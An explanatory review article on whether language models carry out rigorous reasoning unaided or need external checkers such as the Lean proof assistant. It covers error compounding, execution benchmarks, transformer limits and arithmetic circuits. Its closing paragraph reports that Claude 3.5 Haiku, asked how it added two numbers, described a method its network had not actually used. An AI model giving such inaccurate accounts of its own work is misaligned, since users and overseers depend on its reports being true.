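# Do language models reason rigorously on their own, or do they need external formal checkers?

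## Informal reasoning, formal proof and the question at issue

A large language model is a program that continues text. It has learned from a very large body of writing to estimate which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next, and it produces an answer by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people now use them to write mathematical proofs, plans and computer programs. This work requires rigor, meaning that each step has to follow from the ones before it, and a single wrong step can invalidate the result. Researchers disagree about how much of this work the models do themselves and how much depends on other programs that calculate, search or check.

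Several AI laboratories reported gold-medal-level results after the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The blogger gasstationmanager noted in *Thoughts on Informal and Formal Reasoning* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had used arguments in ordinary prose, while ByteDance Seed and Harmonic had used Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step.

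### What a reasoning model adds

Training on human text teaches a model what reasoning looks like on the page. In *Thinking Machines*, a review of mathematical reasoning in language models, Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026) point out that this training supplies no explicit mechanism for tracking intermediate results. The model has only the text so far and the numerical activity that text produces inside the network. Written intermediate steps, usually called a *chain of thought*, therefore help. To find 46 × 12, a model that has already written 460 and 92 only has to add them, while a model that must answer immediately has to do the whole calculation at once.

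A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, describe this training, using DeepSeek's R1 model as their example. The developers collect many problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer for each problem, the program checks the answer, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make texts ending in correct answers more likely. The program checks only the answer, so the steps leading to it may be wrong. The resulting chains often contain sentences such as "Wait, hold on, is that correct?", which *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) classifies as self-checking. Kambhampati and colleagues warn against assuming that such phrases serve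 the same function for a model as for a person.

### Informal proof, formal proof and the tools between them

An *informal proof* is an argument in ordinary mathematical prose, and readers judge whether it holds. Most published mathematics takes this form. Asperti and colleagues observe that informal proof follows no fixed list of rules, and that even very careful prose leaves out a great deal of logical detail. A *formal proof* includes all of this detail. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes it as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that in practice a computer does the checking.

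A *proof assistant* is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the one mathematicians use most. Its mathematical library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems by Hales's count, and a new proof can cite any of them. Lean's *kernel*, a small program at its core, does the final check of each proof.

A proof assistant checks a proof that someone else supplies. A *solver* instead searches for an answer by applying fixed rules to formally stated constraints or premises. van Doorn (2024), in *The internals of Lean*, makes this distinction between proof assistants and automated theorem provers, which take only a statement and either find a proof or fail. Another common type of solver, the SAT solver, looks for a way to make a set of true-or-false conditions hold together.

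Someone also has to translate the informal argument into a formal one. For the Kepler conjecture, Hales's own subject, which concerns the densest packing of spheres, the formal proof took about 20 work-years and runs to about 500,000 lines. When AI does the translation, it is called *autoformalization*. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an autoformalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean that its system wrote in 11 days.

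### One theorem, written twice

The sum of two even integers is even. A handout for students, Bates College's *Proclamations and Proofs* (2012), defines an even integer as twice some integer and then proves the theorem in a few lines, which come to this:

> Take even integers m and n. There are integers j and k with m = 2j and n = 2k. Then m + n = 2j + 2k = 2(j + k). Since j + k is an integer, m + n is even.

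Here is the same argument in Lean, adapted from Lean's tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Int) : Prop := ∃ k : Int, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (m n : Int) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hn
  exists j + k
  rw [hj, hk, Int.mul_add]
```

The first line defines `IsEven`, a property that an integer n has if there exists (∃) an integer k with n = 2 × k. The next two lines state the theorem. They take two integers, m and n, and two assumptions, labeled `hm` and `hn`, that m and n are even. The claim that m + n is even comes after the colon. The word `by` begins a list of *tactics*, which are commands that build the proof.

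Each `obtain` line unpacks an assumption. `hm` is the assumption that m is twice some number, and the first `obtain` names that number j and the fact m = 2 × j `hj`. The second does the same for n, with k and `hk`. The line `exists j + k` gives j + k as the number whose double is m + n, which leaves m + n = 2 × (j + k) to prove. The last line replaces m and n using `hj` and `hk`, then multiplies out the right-hand side using `Int.mul_add`, the library's name for the distributive law. Both sides are then 2 × j + 2 × k, which completes the proof.

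The two proofs make different details explicit. The prose proof uses the distributive law without mentioning it, while the Lean proof has to cite it. The prose proof states that j + k is an integer, which Lean infers from the types of j and k. *Prove that the sum of two even integers is even*, an annotated version of the prose argument, notes that the writer needs two different letters, because using k for both would cover only the case where m and n are equal. A hurried reader might miss this mistake, but Lean prevents it because each `obtain` introduces a new number.

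*Introduction to Lean* explains that the tactics after `by` make up a small program that constructs a *proof term*, a single expression in Lean's core language. Lean passes only this term to the kernel. In the example, the term takes j and k from the assumptions and combines j + k with a proof that m + n equals twice that sum. The kernel computes which statement the term proves and compares it with the statement of the theorem. Tactics can be arbitrarily complicated because they are what *Type Checking in Lean 4* calls "untrusted code": a faulty tactic may fail to build a proof, but any proof it does build must still pass the kernel's check. *What is the kernel?* gives this as the reason for keeping the kernel small. Other programmers can write their own kernels and recheck the same proofs.

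If a language model had written `exists j * k`, the last line would fail and Lean would report an error. If it had written 3 instead of 2 in the definition, every later line would still work, and the kernel would accept a theorem called `even_add_even` about multiples of three. Lean's reference manual treats whether a theorem has a valid proof and what its statement means as separate questions. The second concerns *faithfulness*, whether the formal text means what the informal text meant, which the kernel can't check because it has no access to the informal text.

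### Three questions

Disputes about whether language models "can reason" run together at least three questions.

1. Can a model find a correct argument unaided?
2. Can it carry out and check that argument reliably unaided?
3. Can other people know that it did, without an outside check?

The first two questions follow a distinction that Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* between planning (deciding on the steps and their order) and execution (carrying them out). In the even-number example, the plan is to write each number as a double, add them, and take out the factor of two. The execution is the algebra. A model that finds a proof in one attempt out of fifty does well on the first question for that problem but badly on the second, particularly if it cannot tell which attempt succeeded.

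The third question concerns the evidence that a model's argument is correct. A correct final answer is weak evidence, because a model can reach it through flawed logic or errors that happen to cancel out. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and adds that models whose training rewarded only final answers often declare faulty proofs valid. Even if a model never made mistakes, its readers would still need a way to find that out. A formal proof can settle this third question but leave the others open, because the kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person, a model or a blind search produced it.

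### The main positions

Zhang (2025) argues in *Comprehension Without Competence* that explaining a procedure and performing it are disconnected inside language models, so a model can describe a method perfectly and still fail to apply it. He attributes this to the architecture and to training on next-token prediction, and does not expect larger models or better prompts to fix it.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that models are useful sources of candidate plans but can neither plan nor check plans on their own. They argue that a sound external verifier should decide which plans to accept. A *verifier* is anything that accepts or rejects a proposed answer, and it is *sound* if it never accepts an invalid plan or proof. They tested models of the GPT-4 generation, before reasoning models appeared.

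Sinha and colleagues argue that when a model fails at a long task, it often has the right plan but makes mistakes carrying it out. These mistakes become rarer in larger models and in models that write a chain of thought first, so they are weak evidence that models can't reason.

Defenders of natural-language proof, such as Shao and colleagues, hold that a model can learn to find faults in informal proofs, including its own, without a reference solution. They call this *self-verification* and consider it particularly important for open problems, which have no known solution.

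### What counts as external

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "external". Zhang restricts his claim to models without tools and without "explicit reasoning scaffolds". He counts a reasoning model's long chain of thought as such a scaffold, which he says works around the weakness without fixing it. Sinha and colleagues count the same chain of thought as part of what the model can do. Zhang and Sinha's group could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the model did the work "by itself". The narrower use of "external", which excludes the chain of thought, is clearer. The same network produces both the chain of thought and the answer, and no other program corrects it along the way, so a model that relies on a chain of thought is still working unaided.

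A model can also write a short program for a Python interpreter to run, or pass a set of constraints to a solver. The tool then carries out the steps outside the network, by fixed rules. Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish tool calls from the chain of thought because, they argue, a tool call must have a meaning outside the model. The model still has to formulate the problem, however, and if it does so incorrectly, a solver can return a correct solution to the problem it was given that doesn't answer the original question.

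A checker controlled by someone other than the model offers more assurance, because the user no longer depends on the model's account of what happened. For high-stakes cases, Lean's manual recommends that the person who wants the theorem write its statement in a trusted environment and check the proposed proof against that statement in isolation. The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with possibly malicious ones. This is the only arrangement described so far that directly addresses the third question.

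A model can also work alone but owe its ability to an external checker used in training. A program checked R1's answers during training, but the finished model runs without it. Kambhampati and colleagues describe this training as "compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters". The "external verifier" of Shao and colleagues is harder to classify, because it is itself a trained language model, and in their final experiments a single model both writes the proofs and judges them.

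In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) proposes sorting verifiers by where their standard of correctness comes from. On this view, a second language model is external to the first but not independent of it, because both are prone to the same kinds of error. Running a program or taking a physical measurement does not have that weakness. When a model writes both a formal statement and its proof, and Lean checks them, Yin gives the proof one of the highest grades on the scale and the statement the lowest.

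## How reliably models carry out a plan they already have

A model that has found the right plan still has to carry it out, and in a long argument even rare mistakes add up. Sinha and colleagues express this in a formula. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what came before, and never repairs a mistake. It then completes H steps without error with probability p multiplied by itself H times, or pᴴ. To find the length of task that it completes with probability s, set pᴴ equal to s and take logarithms:

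H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete about 69 steps half the time, since ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) is about 69. At 99.9% accuracy, it can complete about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point therefore lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long, but it would barely raise the model's score on a benchmark of short questions. Sinha and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks can give a false impression that progress is slowing.

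Half the time is a low standard for a proof, however. Stricter standards shorten the task considerably:

| Step accuracy | Steps completed 50% of the time | 90% of the time | 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

Neither assumption behind the formula holds exactly. Step accuracy changes during a task, and mistakes make further mistakes more likely, but models sometimes notice and correct an error. The formula is therefore most useful as a baseline. If a model does better or worse than pᴴ, random slips at a constant rate don't fully explain its performance.

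### A test with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task to measure execution alone, with no planning or outside knowledge required. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At each turn the model receives the plan, which is one or more words, and has to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. In one simplified example in the prompt, *apple* is 5, *banana* is 0, *cherry* is 7 and *grape* is −4. The correct answer is 5 after "apple, banana" and 8 after "cherry, grape" on the next turn.

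The researchers first gave open models of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families one word per turn and did not allow chain of thought. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although the small models could already do a single step. Size therefore made the models more reliable at something they already knew how to do.

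The model made almost no errors in looking up words or adding pairs of numbers when tested on each skill separately. Its accuracy fell when it had to keep a running total, and fell faster when it also had to look up words. The main difficulty was keeping track of the current state of the calculation.

Qwen3-32B's step accuracy started close to 100% and must have dropped along the way, since a constant accuracy would have to be about 95% for half of all runs to fail by turn 15. Two possible causes are the growing length of the text and the buildup of the model's own mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the record of the model's earlier answers with one containing a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

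Both causes mattered. Even with an entirely correct record, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) stayed nearly perfect. Adding more errors to the record lowered accuracy in all of these models, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*. They suggest it results from training a model to continue text in the most likely way, because a text full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another.

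Reasoning models did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier answers in their history were wrong as when they were all correct. The researchers offer two possible reasons. Training that rewards correct answers may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The software also deletes the chain of thought from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn more independently. Prompting an ordinary Gemma 3 model to think step by step did not remove the effect.

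The last experiment put all the words into a single message and searched for the longest list that a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, none of the models tested this way got beyond six words. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100. These were the results for the leading reasoning models of 2025:

| Model | Steps in a single turn |
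|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

By the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet's to about one in 1,900. Because a list of numbers can be added in any order, a network could in principle learn to do many of the additions at once. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a chain of matrix multiplications, which is harder to do in parallel. The models could not multiply even two matrices without a chain of thought, but again got much further with one. The researchers describe success on such artificial tasks as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, where a model has many possible actions and several plans may be correct.

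### Do reasoning models collapse on long puzzles?

A few months earlier, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from failures on long tasks. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, restacking blocks and ferrying pairs of people across a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. A simulator checked every move.

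The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. On each puzzle, their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Around that size, their chains of thought also became shorter, even though they were well below their output limit. In a further test, the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. Performance did not improve, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same size.

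Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the experiment had confused limits on reasoning with limits on output. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the solution with at most 12 or 13 disks. Some models had written that they would stop to avoid making the answer too long. The river puzzle with six or more pairs and a boat for three has no solution, yet the original scoring counted models as failing when they didn't solve it. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy.

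Lawsen acknowledged that this last test had too few trials for firm statistics. He also conceded that most models' accuracy had collapsed before nine disks, far below the output limit, and suggested the models had stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable river puzzles and all towers of more than 12 disks. They pointed out that the first wrong move usually came too early for an output limit to explain, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. Removing the randomness in how R1 picks tokens did not prevent the collapse. They also supplied an algorithm for the checkers puzzle, which is less familiar than the Tower of Hanoi, and again found no meaningful improvement.

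They rejected the use of programs because they wanted to know whether models could carry out the steps themselves. This part of the dispute is largely about which ability to measure. A correct program is good evidence that a model has the plan, but because an interpreter runs the program, the result doesn't show how well the model would have carried out the plan alone.

The objections don't change the central observation that reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes well within their output limits, even when given the algorithm. This fits Sinha and colleagues' view that the models had the right plan but failed to carry it out. But accumulating slips can't explain all the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the 31 moves for five disks, yet failed the 11-move river puzzle with three pairs after about four valid moves. Here the model probably never had a correct plan, and Shojaee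 and colleagues suspect that it had seen few such puzzles in training. The model also made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten, which we wouldn't expect if its accuracy per move were constant.

The evidence is weaker for the broader suggestion in "The Illusion of Thinking" that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Among models released in the same year, the best result on the running-sum task rose from just over 100 steps for R1 to 2,176 for GPT-5. This growth shows that the point at which models collapsed in early 2025 was not a fixed limit, though it doesn't rule out a barrier at some greater number of steps.

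### Carrying exact values through 196 steps

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had a language model carry out MD5, a procedure that turns a message into a short string called a digest by updating four 32-bit numbers over 64 rounds. MD5 is designed so that the digest can't be guessed from partial work, so the model has to get every round right. Pai and Xian gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, short instructions and tools that did the arithmetic exactly. The model had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and copy the four numbers correctly from one call to the next.

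Of the 34 runs through the main provider that produced a digest, 21 (62%) produced the correct one. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, the formula predicts 14%. Pai and Xian conclude that compounding errors are not a fundamental barrier as long as the model's context is managed well. However, another 71 runs through the same provider produced no digest because the model looped or stopped early, or the researchers aborted the run during development. If all 105 runs count, the success rate is 20%, not far above the predicted 14%. The experiment shows that a modest open model can carry exact values through 196 dependent steps, but how often it does so is uncertain.

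Some mistakes were systematic. In seven long runs, the model skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, which it did in none of the successful runs. This recurring gap conflicts with the formula's assumption that errors are independent.

In a harder version, a second copy of the model replaced the arithmetic tools. It computed each operation three times, and the majority answer was used. The two copies could still produce correct digests. When they failed, the cause was usually a number copied wrongly between calls, and rarely an arithmetic error. In the running-sum experiment, too, keeping track of the state was harder than performing the individual operations.

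The chain of thought was again essential. When the software deleted it after each call, the success rate collapsed, although the network, the prompt and the input stayed the same. Deleting it had not caused this problem in the running-sum task, perhaps because a model there needs only the previous total and the new words. In MD5 the model also has to keep track of which step it is on in a longer procedure.

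### The same problem in different words

A model may also carry out a procedure correctly for one wording of a problem and fail for another. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) argues that a reasoning test should cover a family of problems that follow the same rule, including larger versions and equivalent wordings. It counts a model as competent only if the model answers correctly across the whole family.

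Their main test is about people standing in a line. The prompt lists their names, followed by statements in shuffled order that compare each person with the next. The question is whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. They make a matched version by rewording some of the statements, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffling the statements again. The order of the people, the question and the correct answer stay the same.

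On questions involving 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original versions correctly. It answered both versions correctly in only 56.8% of pairs, and exactly one in 32.7%. Random guessing would give 50% on single questions and 25% on pairs. Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version, averaged over all lengths, from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" to 78% of the reworded questions, although half of the correct answers were "no".

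GPT-5.4, a newer reasoning model, did much better when it used more reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | 4 to 1,024 people: original wording | 4 to 1,024 people: changed wording | 2,048 people: original wording | 2,048 people: changed wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 64.5% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% |

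At high effort, the model was almost perfect with up to 1,024 people, but with 2,048 its accuracy was 94% on one wording and 65% on the other. It had not run out of tokens, and it wrote slightly more reasoning for the changed wording than for the original.

Length alone may not explain that gap, because the placement of the rewritten statements also changed. Up to 1,024 people, they all came from one end of the line, but with 2,048 they were scattered along it at random. Jiang and Zhai found that scattering usually lowered accuracy at shorter lengths. The largest drop they report is 7.7 points, in a model using minimal reasoning, so scattering may not account for the 29-point gap by itself. They did not test the two changes separately, and they do not attribute the gap to length alone.

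They also point out that a model can answer the question without following the whole line, by finding the one person who appears in only one comparison and is placed in front of somebody there. Failures with long lists may therefore come from searching a long text or handling the wording, and they don't measure how many steps of inference a model can chain together.

A smaller test without such a shortcut gave models if-then rules with invented words and asked whether a conclusion followed. With 32 rules, all eight models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, scored within four points of guessing on the original wording. However, they ran with little or no reasoning, and longer rule lists included more irrelevant rules as well as requiring longer proofs.

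A reasoning version of Qwen3.5-27B lost accuracy on the people-in-line task mainly because it didn't finish some answers within the limit of 24,000 tokens. It got at least 99.6% of its completed answers right on either wording. Over all questions, its accuracy was 87.0% on the original wording and 79.1% on the changed one.

### Models of late 2026

Two benchmarks from the autumn of 2026 include much newer models, though neither measures how well models carry out a long plan they are given. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as sorting a list, editing a string of letters or counting objects in a picture. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and the models had no tools. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly.

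Under a stricter standard, a model passed a group only if it answered all four variants correctly four times each, 16 answers in total. The same five models passed an average of 85.8% of groups, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Errors compound here over repeated attempts, much as they do over the steps of a long task. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on every attempt would pass only about 61% of the groups. The actual figures are higher because the errors are concentrated in particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six recorded attempts. The other half came from questions that it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, which is the clearer sign of unreliable execution.

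Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to misreading images, which has little to do with proof. On mathematical and algorithmic questions, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 98.3% of the groups, and Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon each passed 97.5%. These scores can depend heavily on how much the model reasons. At low effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's score fell to 55.1%. The smallest models made most of the slips in simple text procedures. In 42 of 132 such failures, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

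These figures probably overstate how often models fail at everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People working without tools also made mistakes, correctly answering 90.8% of the questions they saw, one from each group. The researchers did not test how consistent people would be over repeated attempts.

New models still do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which each event has to cause the next. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (running in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code) scored about a fifth as high on 13-stage sequences as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score dropped least when it ran in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI. The models had to devise the code as well as make every stage work, so these scores reflect failures of both planning and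 execution.

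## Why explaining a procedure and performing it can come apart inside the network

Zhang illustrates the gap between explaining a procedure and performing it with two answers from Claude Sonnet 4. When asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, the model answered that 9.11 was larger and calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21. When asked how to compare decimals in general, it described lining up the decimal points and comparing digit by digit, used the same two numbers as its example, and correctly concluded that 9.9 was larger.

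Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome" and attributes it to how the network represents symbols, how it calculates with them, and what its training rewards.

### Zhang's three causes

Nearly all language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers. Most layers have two parts. *Attention* brings information from earlier positions into each position, and a *feed-forward network* then transforms the result at each position separately. One run through the stack, called a *forward pass*, produces one token.

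The first cause Zhang proposes is that embeddings mix the different meanings of a symbol. In training text, "9.11" can be a date, a software version or a number, and he argues that the model can't reliably ignore the meanings that don't apply. In his tests, a small Llama 2 model continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", but continued "9.9 is a" with "number" and "decimal". The embedding of "10" was also much closer to that of "1" than to that of "9".

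This evidence is weak. The phrase "9.11 is a" is ambiguous, so the continuations don't show that the model would treat 9.11 as a date in a subtraction. Later layers can also use the surrounding text to change the initial embedding. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* describes a more orderly system inside the network, in which some periodic patterns represent a number's approximate size and others represent properties such as whether it is odd or even.

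The second cause concerns calculation. When a model is given 43 × 78, attention can gather the two numbers and the multiplication sign. But Zhang argues that attention only forms weighted averages, so the feed-forward networks have to produce 3,354. He proves that a common type of feed-forward network, built with the ReLU function, can't multiply exactly. Its output is made up of flat pieces, while the graph of multiplication is curved, so the two can't match everywhere. He concludes that training fills these networks with stored patterns instead of a method.

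But the proof covers an unlimited range of numbers. A surface made of flat pieces can pass exactly through any finite set of points, including all 100 products of two single digits, which are the only products long multiplication requires. Zhang also found that Llama 2's internal state moved gradually toward its final state from layer to layer. An algorithm spread over several layers could produce this too, so the finding doesn't show that the model was only matching patterns.

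The third cause is the training objective. Predicting the next token teaches a model both to write "to multiply, first break one number into parts" and to write "56 × 76 = 4256", but Zhang thinks nothing in the training connects the two. He wrote 250 arithmetic problems in three forms: an explanation of the method, an equation, and a sentence about a real situation with the result. Inside Llama 2, the explanations clustered separately from the other two forms.

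Zhang acknowledges that his two-dimensional maps of these groups may not capture all the relevant structure. Distances between the group averages showed the same separation. But texts in such different styles would probably form separate groups anyway, and separate groups can still influence each other. To test for this influence, a researcher would have to change one part of the network's activity and observe the effect on the rest.

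Zhang extends the argument from arithmetic to relationships between people. In one study he cites, GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This gap may reflect difficulty recalling a fact from the less familiar direction rather than difficulty reasoning from facts given in the prompt.

His argument leaves out tools and reasoning scaffolds, and his experiments centered on the Llama 2, Claude and GPT-4 families. He expects reasoning models to face similar constraints but leaves that for others to test.

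### A small network that learned to multiply

An experiment with a very small transformer distinguishes what a network can represent from what it learns. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained networks to multiply two four-digit numbers. After ordinary training on questions and answers, a two-layer network got less than 1% of the problems right, and a 12-layer network did no better.

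They then trained a two-layer network on examples that included the intermediate steps, and removed more of these steps in each round until only the question and answer remained. The finished network answered every problem correctly without writing any intermediate steps. Its first layer picked out pairs of digits and stored information about their products at different positions in the text. Its second layer collected the products needed for each digit of the answer. The network wrote the answer one digit at a time, starting with the units, so it used several forward passes.

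With ordinary training, the network had learned to produce the first and last digits of the answer but not most of the middle ones, which depend on many digit products at once. Adding a training signal that made the network predict a running sum also solved the problem, without any written steps. These results contradict Zhang's claim that the architecture makes exact multiplication impossible, at least for numbers of this size. But they support his narrower point that a network trained on next-token prediction can learn something other than a general method.

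The layout of the input digits may also matter. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to the usual arrangement of digits in a single line. It reports that a network with 321 parameters is enough when the digit products are arranged in a grid.

### What one forward pass can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of operations one after another in each forward pass, however long the input is. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies this limit using *Boolean circuits*, networks of simple gates that combine true and false values. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from an input to the answer. Gates that don't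 depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps have to happen in sequence.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input gets longer. The number of gates can grow, but no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The circuits use NOT gates, which take one input, and AND, OR and MAJORITY gates, which take any number. A MAJORITY gate outputs true if more than half of its inputs are true. Under certain assumptions about numerical precision, one forward pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰.

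Many useful problems are in TC⁰, including sorting a list of numbers. One that probably isn't is working out where five cups in a row end up after a long list of instructions for rearranging them. Each instruction applies to the arrangement left by the one before. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer with fixed numerical precision can't solve this problem in one pass for lists of every length. If precision may grow with the length of the input, the result depends on a standard conjecture in complexity theory.

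Li and colleagues state that multiplying two binary numbers is in TC⁰, but Zhang cites them in support of his second claim and states that multiplication lies outside it. They also prove that transformers with fixed precision are limited to AC⁰, a smaller class that has no MAJORITY gates and doesn't contain multiplication. That limit would support Zhang's claim better, but it rules out only a single network that multiplies numbers of every length, so it can't explain failures at a particular length, such as four digits.

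### What written steps add

Li and colleagues' main theorem is that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that circuits of size T can solve, if it first writes T intermediate steps. In the proof, each step computes one gate. For example, a circuit might apply a NOT gate to its first input, then use an AND gate to combine the result with its second input. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the model first writes 1, the result of NOT 0, and then writes 1 again, the result of 1 AND 1.

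At each step, information attached to the current position in the text identifies the next gate and its inputs. Attention fetches the input values, the feed-forward network computes the gate, and the model writes the result as a token. The next forward pass can start from this token, so the computation gets deeper without changing the network.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on problems of this kind. On the rearrangement problem, networks that answered immediately were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing among five possibilities. Networks that wrote out the intermediate arrangements solved it well. A third group learned to predict the intermediate arrangements but couldn't read them back before answering. These networks did less well than those that wrote the steps, which suggests that written steps help mainly because the network can reuse them.

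The number of steps in a chain of thought also matters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a chain adds little to a transformer's power if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but considerably more if it grows in proportion to the input's length.

These theorems show that suitable networks exist, but not that training will produce them. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length, and their construction builds the order of the gates into the network, whereas a trained model has to work out the next step itself. The theorems also don't establish how often a trained model will make mistakes. They rule out one argument that transformers can't carry out long procedures, but experiments are needed to find out whether actual models do so reliably.

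### How trained models do arithmetic

Researchers have found arithmetic inside ordinary language models that looks more like Zhang's description. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four open models answering short problems such as 226 − 68 without written steps. They replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem and measured how the answer changed. This technique, *activation patching*, shows which components an answer depends on.

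In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the answers depended mainly on about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late feed-forward networks. Most of these neurons responded to simple numerical patterns. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it made every number in that range more likely. Others responded to patterns such as the first number being even. The model gave the correct answer, 158, because several of these neurons made it more likely at once.

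Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", something between memorizing every answer and following a general algorithm. To test the explanation, they switched off all the neurons associated with one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and fell less on other problems.

Zhang cites this study as evidence for stored patterns, and it supports that claim for the problems it tested. But those problems used numbers only up to about 1,000, each of which Llama 3 processes as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues caution that a model that processes digits separately might work differently. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers accurately and identified the algorithms it had learned.

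In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described a method the network had not used, the usual school one of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

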